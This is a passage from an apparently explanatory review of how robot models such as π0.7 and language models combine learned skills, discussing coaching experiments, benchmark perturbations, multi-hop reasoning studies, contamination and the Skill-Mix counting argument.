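Tao and colleagues conclude that the stuck robots had the skill to continue but lacked the next step. Their figures only partly support this, because even with the correct instruction, the robot failed to complete the next step within the time allowed in most restarts. It may have had the skill in general but been unable to use it from the position where it was stuck.

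The coach also had an easier job than a person facing a new appliance, because it chose from a ready-made list of steps worded like the commands the robot models had been trained on. For warming a croissant, the two steps were to put the croissant in the pan and to turn on the front right burner. The coach only had to decide which step to give next and when.

Constant coaching by the vision-language model lowered one robot model's overall success rate from 47.4% to 41.9%. The coaching rescued 28.7% of the attempts that would otherwise have failed, but it disrupted others that would have succeeded. The researchers got a better result by using the coach only for practice. They kept the successful coached attempts, replaced the step-by-step instructions with the original command, and trained the robot model on this data. It then succeeded 56.8% of the time without a coach, in kitchens not used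 for practice.

During this training, Tao and colleagues did not change the part of the network that produces movements, so the robot model learned what should happen next while its physical skills stayed the same. π0.7's coaching sessions taught much the same thing, but to a separate high-level policy.

Ai and colleagues suggest in their release announcement that a future system could "think through" an unfamiliar task, try its ideas on the robot and revise the plan. They do not report a test in which a language model with no air fryer coaching gives π0.7 the instructions. If such a test succeeded, no person would have supplied the order of the steps, and the objection about the coach would be much weaker.

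### Who supplied what

On the published evidence, the coach combined the steps into a task, and π0.7 did any combining that took place within the steps. The table shows the source of each part of the air fryer task in the three versions of the experiment.

| | Single command | Human coach | No coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Person | Person | Person |
| Steps | π0.7, which did not finish them | Coach | High-level policy, trained on coaching sessions |
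| Order and timing | π0.7 | Coach | High-level policy, trained on coaching sessions |
| Wording | Person, in one sentence | Coach | High-level policy, trained on the coaches' wording |
| Target image | None mentioned | None in one version, world model in the other | World model, at least in the company's video |
| Movement | π0.7 | π0.7 | π0.7 |

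## Other evidence that robots recombine skills

The air fryer and bagel tasks cover only a few combinations of skills, and compositional generalization has to extend to many. π0.7 also did well in most of its developers' tests of short tasks without a coach, familiar chores in reverse, and tasks for which the robot had no data. Outside researchers have tested other robot models more strictly by deliberately leaving combinations out of the training data, and those models often failed.

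### Short tasks from a single command

Ai and colleagues tested the robot on several short tasks for which they had collected no robot data, giving it a single command for each. The tasks were pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice, spinning a desk fan and a set of gears, and wiping a ruler and a pair of headphones with a cloth. The paper shows the scores only in a bar chart.

The French press task has the strictest scoring. The robot earns its one point only if it pushes the plunger through the coffee to the bottom, so the task's average progress equals its success rate.

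RT-2 could not learn wiping from the web, but π0.7 had probably practised it, since another of the company's tasks is to spray a window and wipe it dry with a paper towel. Headphones are small and curved, though, and they move when the cloth pushes them, so the robot could not simply repeat what it does with a window. Spinning a fan may be easier than it looks, because a light push on one blade is enough.

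The tasks are varied but few, and Ai and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. They write that π0.7 works well on "some" short new tasks and that they can "often" get it to do simple ones, which implies that other tasks failed, but they don't say how many. Six successes in seven tasks would be stronger evidence than six in thirty. To measure the success rate, the company could list common verbs and household objects, remove the pairs that make no sense, draw tasks at random from the rest and report every result.

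### Reversing a familiar chore

Two other tests come closer to the strict definition of Keysers and colleagues. In the training data, the robot clears tables by putting trash in a trash bin and dishes in a tub called a bussing bin. In the test, Ai and colleagues asked it to put the trash in the bussing bin and the dishes in the trash bin.

| | Trash bin | Bussing bin |
|---|---|---|
| Trash | Training | Test |
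| Dishes and utensils | Test | Training |

The test used 12 objects, seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of trash, each worth one point. A robot that followed its habit instead of the instruction would score zero, and one that chose a bin at random would average six, so a score well above six would mean that the instruction had changed what the robot did. The older models struggled, and π0.7 did significantly better, but again the paper gives no percentages.

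The grid makes the test look somewhat stricter than it is. The training data is so large that it probably includes a robot throwing away a paper cup or a plastic fork. The movements are also easy, because dropping a plate into one bin is much like dropping it into another. So the test shows whether words can direct familiar movements to a new place, but not whether the model can produce a new movement.

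In the second reversed chore, the robot had to take food from the microwave and put it in the fridge. Two of the six points are for moving the plate, and the other four are for opening and closing the two doors. A robot could score 67% by opening and closing both doors without touching the food, so a fairly high average on this task doesn't show that the robot ever did what the user wanted.

With words alone, π0.7 apparently could not reliably override what it had learned from recordings that all went from fridge to microwave. It could when it was also given a subgoal image, a generated picture of the plate in the fridge. The same network produced the movements in both cases, so it must already have been able to make them. The link between the instruction and those movements was too weak, and the world model helped to strengthen it.

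The images also helped π0.7 follow oddly worded requests, such as to pick up "the fruit on the largest plate", though it did better than the older models even without them. The robot has to compare the plates, find the fruit on the right one and then make an ordinary grasp, so here it is recombining concepts rather than movements.

### Moving a skill to another robot

In other tests, the robot's body was the new element. The table shows the chores that Ai and colleagues gave to one robot when the recordings of those chores came from another. The UR5e is a long, heavy industrial arm, while the small robot has two light arms.

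| Task | Robots with recordings | Test robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small, two arms | All three models did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | UR5e, two arms | Small, two arms | π0.5 did poorly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting shirts in a bag | Small, two arms | UR5e, one arm | π0.7 did much better than the others |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Small, two arms | UR5e, two arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

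The older models could also transfer simple chores, but π0.7 extended this ability to cases in which copying the original movements would not work. On the small robot, human operators hold the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other. The UR5e had only one arm for this job, so π0.7 used the robot's height to lower the shirt into the bag.

Something similar happened with folding. On the small robot, operators tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which better suits the position of that robot's longer arms. The folding recordings from the small robot would not have taught the model to do this consistently. It may have learned the grip from other tasks on the UR5e, in which case it combined what it had learned on the two robots.

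It is also easier to be sure that this combination was new. The company collected no laundry folding data on the two-armed UR5e. It struggled to find every air fryer in its data, but it should know which robot made each of its own recordings.

### How π0.7 compared with human operators

For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators to try the shirt folding. They averaged about 375 hours of practice and knew the small robot well, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. An attempt by the robot or an operator could earn one point for each of three folds and up to three for the quality of the result, and only six points counted as a success.

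| | Success rate, per cent | Task progress, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 80.6 | 90.9 |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80.0 | 85.6 |

The success rates are almost equal, but π0.7 made less progress than the operators in failed attempts. Every success counts as 100% progress, so π0.7's failed attempts must have averaged (85.6 − 80) / 20, or 28% of the points. The same calculation gives about 53% for the operators. When an operator failed, the shirt usually ended up at least partly folded, while π0.7 was more likely to fail early.

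The numbers are also less precise than they look. The operators probably didn't make exactly 30 attempts, because 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%, not the reported 80.6%. The paper doesn't say how many attempts π0.7 made. If it also made about 30, the true success rates could easily differ by 15 or 20 percentage points in either direction.

π0.7 came close to the human operators at folding shirts, which is some of the strongest evidence in the paper for transfer. The operators are a sensible comparison because they too had to apply a skill from one robot to another. The result does not show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as people do, since the operators were remotely controlling an arm that the company describes as hard to steer precisely, and they would presumably have improved with practice.

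### Removing the most varied data

Ai and colleagues also compared three versions of π0.7 on some of the short new tasks, because comparisons with the older models can't show which of π0.7's improvements mattered. One version was trained on all the data, another without a random 20% of it, and the third without the 20% that had the greatest variety of tasks.

The version without the most varied data did significantly worse than the other two on every task. It had as much data as the version whose data was cut at random, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between them.

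A simplified example shows why the two cuts can have such different effects. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 episodes has 2,000 episodes of each of 40 common chores and ten episodes of each of 2,000 rare ones. Randomly cutting a fifth of the episodes removes about two episodes of each rare chore. The chance of removing all ten episodes of a given rare chore is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so every chore almost certainly stays in the dataset. Cutting the most varied fifth removes all 2,000 rare chores and leaves only the 40 common ones.

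This is the closest the paper comes to causal evidence for recombination. When the researchers reduced only the variety of the training data, success on new tasks fell, as one would expect if π0.7 performs new tasks by combining skills from many different old ones.

Cutting the rare chores from the training data would also hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks if the model relied on near matches, as critics suspect it did with the air fryer. A recording that closely resembles wiping headphones is most likely to be among the rare chores, so the cut would remove it too. As with the air fryer, removing only the most similar recordings would help separate the two explanations. The paper also doesn't report whether the cut hurt familiar tasks. If it hurt them by the same amount, variety would be helping the model in general rather than helping it recombine skills.

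### How much worse π0.7 does on new tasks

π0.7's success rate of 60–80% on new tasks, against more than 90% on many familiar ones, does not simply mean that the new tasks are harder. The familiar tasks that Ai and colleagues tested include slicing a zucchini, making a peanut butter sandwich, and replacing the bag in a trash can. A failure rate of 20–40% would be a serious problem in a kitchen, but the drop is modest compared with the collapse of the small networks in the "jump" test.

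Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, scored the attempts and compared π0.7 only with its own models and operators. The comparisons show that the company has made progress, but not how π0.7 compares with other developers' models or how it would do on combinations that someone else picked.

### Combinations left out on purpose

Academic researchers usually work with smaller models and less data, which lets them control which combinations a robot has practised. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, built two sets of simulated tasks. In one, a robot picks up a coloured cube and places it on a coloured plate. In the other, it also presses a red or blue button afterwards. The training recordings include every cube, plate and button, but only some of the combinations. For example, the robot learns to put the yellow cube on the yellow plate and the green cube on the green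 plate, and then has to put the yellow cube on the green plate.

The models were π0.5, others from the same family, and Nvidia's robot model GR00T. After fine-tuning on these recordings, they often did well on the familiar combinations but struggled with the new ones.

Yang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to what they call a vision shortcut. If recordings that begin with the same scene always continue the same way, the model can predict the movements from the camera images alone and may not learn to use the instruction. π0.7 faced the same problem in the reversed chores.

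Their remedy, CRAFT, also works as a test of this explanation. It adds two terms to the usual training error:

L_total = L_fm + β L_skill + γ L_cf

- L_fm is the ordinary flow-matching error on the recorded movements.
- L_skill trains the network to form an internal representation of each skill, such as "place on the green plate", that is useful in every recording of that skill and distinct from the representations of other skills.
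- L_cf covers combinations without recordings. The computer keeps a camera image but changes the instruction, for example from the yellow plate to the green one. It then takes the skill representation that results and uses it to predict the movements in a real recording of the robot placing something on the green plate. If the prediction is poor, training corrects the representation.
- β and γ set the weights of the two added terms.

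CRAFT substantially improved success on the new combinations in all three models and both sets of tasks, and also helped π0.5 on a real robot. It uses no recordings of the new combinations, so the models probably had most of the physical skill they needed, but the instruction did not trigger it. Yang and colleagues also describe earlier work by Li (2025), which left the training unchanged and instead blended a model's internal representations of the text for two tasks to combine the behaviours.

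All of these tasks have a fixed order of steps, and only the objects change. They are simpler than loading an air fryer, which makes the failures more worrying.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports an even sharper drop in a simpler setting. A small model called SmolVLA learned to pick up several objects from a table divided into five regions. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in the other two only in the test. Training therefore covered every object and every region, but not every combination of the two.

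The model succeeded in 44% of attempts with familiar pairings and in none with new ones. The arm always reached the correct object in familiar pairings, so those failures came from the grasp, but it did not reliably go to the correct object in new ones. A robot that chose objects at random would probably have succeeded occasionally, so the model had apparently learned where each object belonged and went there instead of looking for it.

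### Altered versions of a standard test

Much of the other evidence comes from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Its four main suites have ten tasks each. The best models now complete nearly all of these tasks, so researchers have begun to change them after training to find out what the models have learned.

*LIBERO-MOR*, published in November 2026, tested models including GR00T-N1.7, a newer version of Nvidia's model. The table gives GR00T-N1.7's success rates, in per cent, for some of the changes the paper made at three levels of severity.

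| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased instruction | 61.5 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Typing errors in the instruction | 61.0 | 56.0 | 42.5 |
| Shifted camera | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Noise in the gripper's position | 59.5 | 33.5 | 16.5 |

The model's robustness to paraphrase does not show that it understands language well and has trouble only with seeing and moving, because a model that did not use the instruction at all would be just as robust. The drop with severe typing errors suggests that GR00T-N1.7 does use the words to some extent. Measuring how much requires changing the task in the instruction, as Yang and colleagues did, and not only the wording.

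*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) made both kinds of change, and also moved objects and altered the surroundings. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks mostly failed when objects were moved or the task was slightly different, even if the new task consisted entirely of parts from the training data. With objects moved in the Goal suite, π0 and an open model called OpenVLA scored zero, while π0.5 scored 38%. The zeros suggest that those two models had learned paths to particular spots. π0.5 seems to have relied less on such paths.

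*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested seven kinds of change separately. The table shows the average success rates for OpenVLA and for OpenVLA-OFT, a version fine-tuned with an improved method.

| Change | OpenVLA, per cent | OpenVLA-OFT, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
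| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 |

The better model performed well under new lighting and backgrounds but poorly when the robot's arm started in a different position. The instruction and the objects were the same, so the failure was in movement.

Changes to the instruction did little harm on average (79.5%), but the effect differed greatly between suites. The figure was 99.0% in the Object suite and only 53.2% in the Goal suite. All ten Goal tasks begin with the same scene, so only the instruction tells the robot what to do. In the Object suite, the robot can infer more about the task from the objects on the table. This is the pattern one would expect from a vision shortcut.

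Newer models are more robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the original LIBERO tasks and, without further training, in 80.03% on the 10,030 altered versions in LIBERO-Plus. With changed instructions, it succeeded in 83.86%. That is a considerable improvement in a year, but it is little evidence of recombination, because the robot is still doing the same task when the camera or lighting changes.

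### Movement or language

When a robot fails a task because it misunderstood the instruction, better training on instructions may be enough, but if it can't make the movements, somebody has to record more of them.

One task in *Do What You Say* (2025) separates these possibilities unusually well. With the original instruction in a changed scene, π0 succeeded 94% of the time, so it had the physical skill. With the instruction rephrased, it succeeded only 32% of the time. A version that first wrote out its reasoning reached 82%, and one that also checked at run time whether its movements matched that reasoning reached 96%. The full method helped much less when the camera was in a different place, raising the success rate from 4% to only 10%.

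The studies that change combinations mostly suggest that the instruction is only weakly linked to the movement. SmolVLA's arm went to the wrong place, and CRAFT improved results without new recordings. Changes to the camera or the arm's starting position cause failures that language training is unlikely to fix.

This fits Physical Intelligence's explanation that its older models were so hard to coach because they could not follow instructions well enough. But it also means that part of π0.7's apparent gain in recombining skills could instead be a gain in following instructions. Users would find the two hard to tell apart, because a robot that can't be instructed to use a skill looks to them like one that lacks it.

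### Why π0.7 may do better than the models in outside tests

None of these studies tested π0.7, so it might fail in the same way, but there is good reason to expect it to do better. The researchers who left combinations out trained their models on narrow sets of recordings, in which the scene alone was often enough to identify the task. π0.7 learned from a huge variety of scenes and chores, so the scene would have identified the task less often, and the instruction would have been more useful.

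The small networks trained on SCAN also became much better at combining "jump" with other words when their training data included more of these combinations. The data study on π0.7 suggests a similar effect.

If this is right, fine-tuning could undo some of the benefit, much as it made π0.5 less responsive to instructions in the study by Hu and colleagues. A business that trains π0.7 further on a few hundred recordings of one job would be giving it the kind of data from which models learn a vision shortcut. Yet many companies that use such models do this because they need success rates well above 80%.

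### GEN-1.5 and the banana

Generalist AI reached similar conclusions about fine-tuning with GEN-1.5, its August 2026 model that can attempt a task after one short demonstration. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The average rose to 83% after ten small adjustments to the model's parameters, using about 50 demonstrations per task.

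Some of the model's other behaviour comes closer to recombination. When Generalist AI gave it separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and of taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row. It also produced the movements between them, including changes of grip that neither demonstration contained. As with the coached air fryer, a person had chosen the steps and their order.

Before the robot swept blocks with a banana and lifted them with a dustpan, the company had fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people using a brush. The robot therefore had not learned the task from a single demonstration, and it was using new tools for a goal it had already seen in training.

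Generalist AI searched descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes from its training data and found nothing that closely resembled this use of a dustpan. The search was more thorough than any Physical Intelligence has described for the air fryer, but it has the same weakness, because it can find only what the descriptions mention. Generalist AI also gives no success rate for the banana or the dustpan, so these examples show that the robot can improvise but not how often it does.

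Generalist AI found that the model improvised more after fewer steps of fine-tuning, which supports the idea that narrow training makes it harder for robots to recombine skills. After a single step, for example, the model removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, although no demonstration had shown this. The company thinks a lightly fine-tuned model can still draw on more of what it learned before.

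Li Yuan reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, called himself cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5. Fan said that success after one demonstration depends on how far the new task is from the training data. If that data already included many zips and jars, the model may have had little left to learn from the demonstration.

The robot may not have needed the demonstration. There are few sensible things to do with a closed pouch, and a model that had learned to open things might unzip it without one. Generalist AI does not report how often the robot succeeded without a demonstration, so we can't tell how much of the 59% success rate came from the demonstration and how much from the scene.

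### G0.7 and tasks that the scene cannot give away

The Chinese company Galaxea tested G0.7, which it released on 24 November 2026, on a task that avoids this problem. The robot faces seven objects and three boxes, and a video of a person shows which object to take and which box to put it in. There are 21 possible combinations, so a robot that guessed would be right about 5% of the time.

According to company figures reported in *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7* (杨, 2026), G0.7 succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at one task under conditions like those in its training and in 66.7% under unfamiliar ones. In a second task, the robot had to track an object hidden under one of several cups while someone shuffled them, and its success rate fell from 93.3% under familiar conditions to 80.0% under unfamiliar ones. Extra training in learning from examples raised the average for the two tasks to 96.7% under familiar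 conditions and 93.3% under unfamiliar ones.

Even 66.7% is far above 5%, so the robot was clearly using the demonstration. But the physical part of the task was simple. G0.7 had to combine a rule from the video with an ordinary movement, much as π0.7 did when it put dishes in the trash.

The model's basic physical skills were weaker. Without training for a particular task, it picked up and placed objects in 12 of 25 attempts on one robot and 27 of 50 on another, or 52% overall. Galaxea still collects about five hours of demonstrations for each longer job, such as folding and packing a delivery box. After that, the robot folded and packed the box in 90% of attempts.

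Galaxea also trained a version of the model without videos of people working. This version succeeded only 12% of the time on the second robot, compared with 54% for the full model. Under unfamiliar conditions, it averaged 50% on the sorting and cup tasks, compared with the full model's 73%. Like the data study on π0.7, this suggests that varied training data, including videos of people, helps a robot handle new situations. But unlike Ai and colleagues, Galaxea does not appear to have replaced the missing videos with an equal amount of other data, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

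## How language models recombine what they have learned

Physical Intelligence compares how π0.7 combines skills to how language models do it. Researchers can test language models much more strictly than robots, because a computer can generate thousands of new questions and mark the answers. Some failures that looked like fixed limits in 2022 and 2023 have since shrunk considerably, but models still get some questions wrong even when they can answer each part on its own.

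### Two facts in one question

Suppose someone asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A language model may give both facts correctly when asked for each separately and still get the combined question wrong.

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after they found it by testing GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those whose parts it answers correctly. If a model knows both facts for 80 questions and answers 48 of them correctly, the gap is 32/80, or 40%.

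Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. Their tasks included finding the birth year of a book's author and translating a word's opposite into Spanish. The table shows the gap for some of the models, averaged over four tasks.

| Model | Gap, per cent |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39 |
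| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 49 |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement leveled off with size. Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. The reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer, did better than ordinary models of the same generation.

Models have also become better at answering without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on questions much like the one about Tesla. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-fact questions, the same models scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. On four-fact questions, every model scored at or near chance.

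### Joining facts in a single pass

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text once through a stack of layers. To answer "radon" immediately, it has to work out 86 in the lower layers and use that number to find the element in the layers above.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of this kind inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. Before it answered, internal features that stand for Texas became active. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

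A model that had only memorized a sentence linking Dallas to Austin would not be expected to switch to Sacramento. The model did compute the state as a step toward the answer, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route. They chose the example because it worked well, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

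Other correct answers may not involve an intermediate step. In a small Llama 3 model, Khandelwal and Pavlick could detect the opposite of a word before the model translated that opposite into Spanish, but they found no trace of a film's director when the model gave the director's birth year. The model's accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer was detectable, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model combined two facts.

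A network can fail to join two facts in one pass even when it has learned both. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The network learned every fact individually, but only some also appeared in two-fact questions during training. The table shows how it did on new two-fact questions.

| First fact practised in two-fact questions | Second fact practised in two-fact questions | Result |
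|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Close to guessing |
| No | No | Close to guessing |

So the network had trouble with the second fact. In a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-fact question, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers have to look up the second, which they had never learned to do for facts that the network had seen only in isolation. Like the small networks in the "jump" test, this one had to be trained on combinations that included an item, not just on the item by itself.

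The researchers then made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four. In effect, the same layers processed the question twice and could look up the second fact on the second pass. This version learned to answer all four kinds of question.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A model can get a similar second round by writing down the intermediate answer. If it first writes that Tesla died at 86, the number becomes part of the text. The model then only has to name element 86, which is a single-fact question, and it can use all its layers to do so. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

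Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, found that language models combined facts more reliably when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had to recall them. They tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of facts from the database Wikidata, with reasoning switched off, and used only chains in which the model could recall each fact. The models combined two recalled facts 37–64% of the time. They succeeded every time when the prompt contained the facts, even under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains.

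Longer chains were hard in both cases. Kimi joined three facts from the prompt 99% of the time but six facts only 29% of the time. Small independent errors would have lowered the rate only to about 98%. A more likely cause is that a single pass has too few layers for so many steps. Writing out the steps avoids this limit because the model makes another pass for each new token.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and GPT-4o on fictional facts, which the models could not have seen before. The models did well on questions that required combining two of these facts when they wrote out the steps, but failed when they did not. Even without writing out the steps, they could sometimes combine a fictional fact with a real one, perhaps because they had seen the real one in many more contexts.

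A model has to learn even how to combine facts from its prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on prompts with three birth years and three statements that two people were born in the same year. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

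### The same question in a different prompt

Greenblatt raised the models' scores without giving them any new information, by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 46% to 60% with two facts and from 18% to 34% with three. Opus 4's rose from 17% to 31% with two facts. The scores probably rose because the extra tokens, though meaningless, give the network more places to do intermediate calculations.

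Repeating the question in the prompt also improved accuracy. On questions that require adding two facts together, such as an age and an atomic number, Claude Opus 4.5 got 64.7% right when the question appeared once and 84.7% when the prompt repeated it five times. The Gemini figures are less certain than the Claude ones because Gemini's reasoning cannot be turned off. Greenblatt marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning, but some reasoning may have been hidden.

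A low score on combined questions can therefore come partly from the prompt, so the 9.7% for GPT-4 should not be read as a precise measure of what it knew how to combine. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) cites studies in which prompts with the same meaning led to very different outputs. It also notes that models do worse as the input gets longer, even if they can solve every part of the task separately.

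They address this by controlling what the model receives each time. A harness, the program that runs a language model and manages its input, can keep a long document in a file and have the model write code that sends short pieces to other copies of itself. Each copy gets a small, familiar task. After training only on short tasks, this system also did well on versions 2 to 64 times as long, while the same model without the harness improved less.

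### Multiplication from familiar pieces

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made that year's best-known argument that language models do not really recombine what they have learned. They tested models on three kinds of multi-step problem: multiplying large numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

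More training did not fix this. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but still very poor on larger ones. Training it on the written steps had the same result. They also continued one training run far beyond the usual stopping point, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

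To find out how the model got its correct answers, the researchers broke each calculation into small steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then 7 × 4 = 28, add 6 to get 34, and write 343. They then counted how often the same chains of steps, with the same numbers, occurred in the training data. Chains that led to correct answers occurred significantly more often than chains that led to wrong ones.

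Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen instead of applying the rules of multiplication. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. This supports their conclusion because the model must have reached those answers some other way, probably from memory.

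The count of chains is weaker evidence than it looks, because a learner that was slowly picking up the rule would also do best on the examples it had practised most. Some of the failure also comes from errors accumulating over many steps, as they do in a robot's longer chores. With an error rate of 1% per step and no corrections, a model would complete 50 steps correctly about 61% of the time and 200 steps about 13% of the time. A person who knew the rules perfectly but was a little careless would show the same decline.

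Reasoning models can check and correct their work, but in early 2025 this had not solved the problem. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on computer-generated mathematics problems. The accuracy of all four fell from nearly perfect to almost zero at the highest levels of difficulty. Checking sometimes introduced errors. In about 38% of the wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had found the right answer and then replaced it.

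### Copies of the test in the training data

A high test score means little if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. They usually check for it by splitting each question into overlapping runs of perhaps a dozen words and searching the training text for the same runs. This method finds exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders often can't run even this search, because most leading companies don't publish their training text.

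Training data can give away the answer to a two-fact question even if it doesn't contain the question itself. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could answer correctly without working out the year if many sentences in its training data mention both the actress and the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

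The other approach is to write tests that nobody could have copied. Researchers have done this with fictional facts and with the 40 templates from which a program generated the *OMEGA* problems. But a developer can still train a model on many similar questions, which raises its score without making it generally better. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) call this "cramming for the leaderboard" in *Skill-Mix*. They suspected it in several models that ranked above Meta's LLaMA-2 on a public leaderboard but did worse than it on their own test.

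### Skill-Mix and its counting argument

Skill-Mix asks a model to write a very short text on a random topic that uses several randomly chosen skills. One prompt requested a text about duelling with a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. In GPT-4's text, the duellist declared that victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

There were 101 skills and 100 topics. A text with k skills could have at most k − 1 sentences, so a model couldn't write one sentence per skill. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples of its grading. The table shows how often models earned full marks in the strictest version, which excluded 17 common skills and gave no credit if the text named the skill. Each model had three attempts per request, and the best one counted.

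| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 22% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of training sentences with a particular set of k skills and a particular topic is at most

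p_sᵏ × p_t × L

- p_s is the average share of sentences that show a given skill, at most 0.0144.
- p_t is the average share that are about a given topic, at most 0.0022.
- L is the number of sentences in the training data, at most 50 billion.

For five skills this gives 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000, or about 0.07. At most 7% of the combinations were therefore in the training data, and reaching 7% would require that none occurred twice. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, at least five of those 12 percentage points, or about 40% of its successes, came from combinations it had not seen.

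The argument depends strongly on the number of skills. With four skills, the formula gives about five sentences per combination, so GPT-4 might have seen every combination. With six, it gives 0.001 sentences per combination, so nearly all successes must involve new combinations.

Two of the inputs are doubtful. The first is the frequencies, which the researchers took from RedPajama, an open collection of text, because GPT-4's training data is secret. If the real data were ten times as large, the figure for five skills would rise to 0.7, far above GPT-4's success rate, and the argument would fail. The figure for six skills would rise only to 0.01, still well below 8%. The second is the assumption that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

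The samples were small too. Each test began with 100 random requests, and excluding the common skills probably left about 39 with five skills and 32 with six. GPT-4's success rates of 12% and 8% would then mean about five successes with five skills and two or three with six. Five successes in 39 are not clearly more than 7%. But if only one combination of six skills in 1,000 was in the training data, a model that could only copy would succeed at least twice in 32 requests in about one of every 2,000 such tests. Most of the evidence against copying therefore comes from the result for six skills.

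This rules out copying a whole text, at least on these assumptions. GPT-4 could still have joined smaller borrowed pieces, such as a stock metaphor and a stock remark about gravity, but it would have had to fit them into a sensible passage about the right topic.

### Practising skills separately or together

Since 2025, much of the research has moved from testing finished models to studying what kind of training teaches them to combine skills. Most of this newer work uses reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that reach the right answer.

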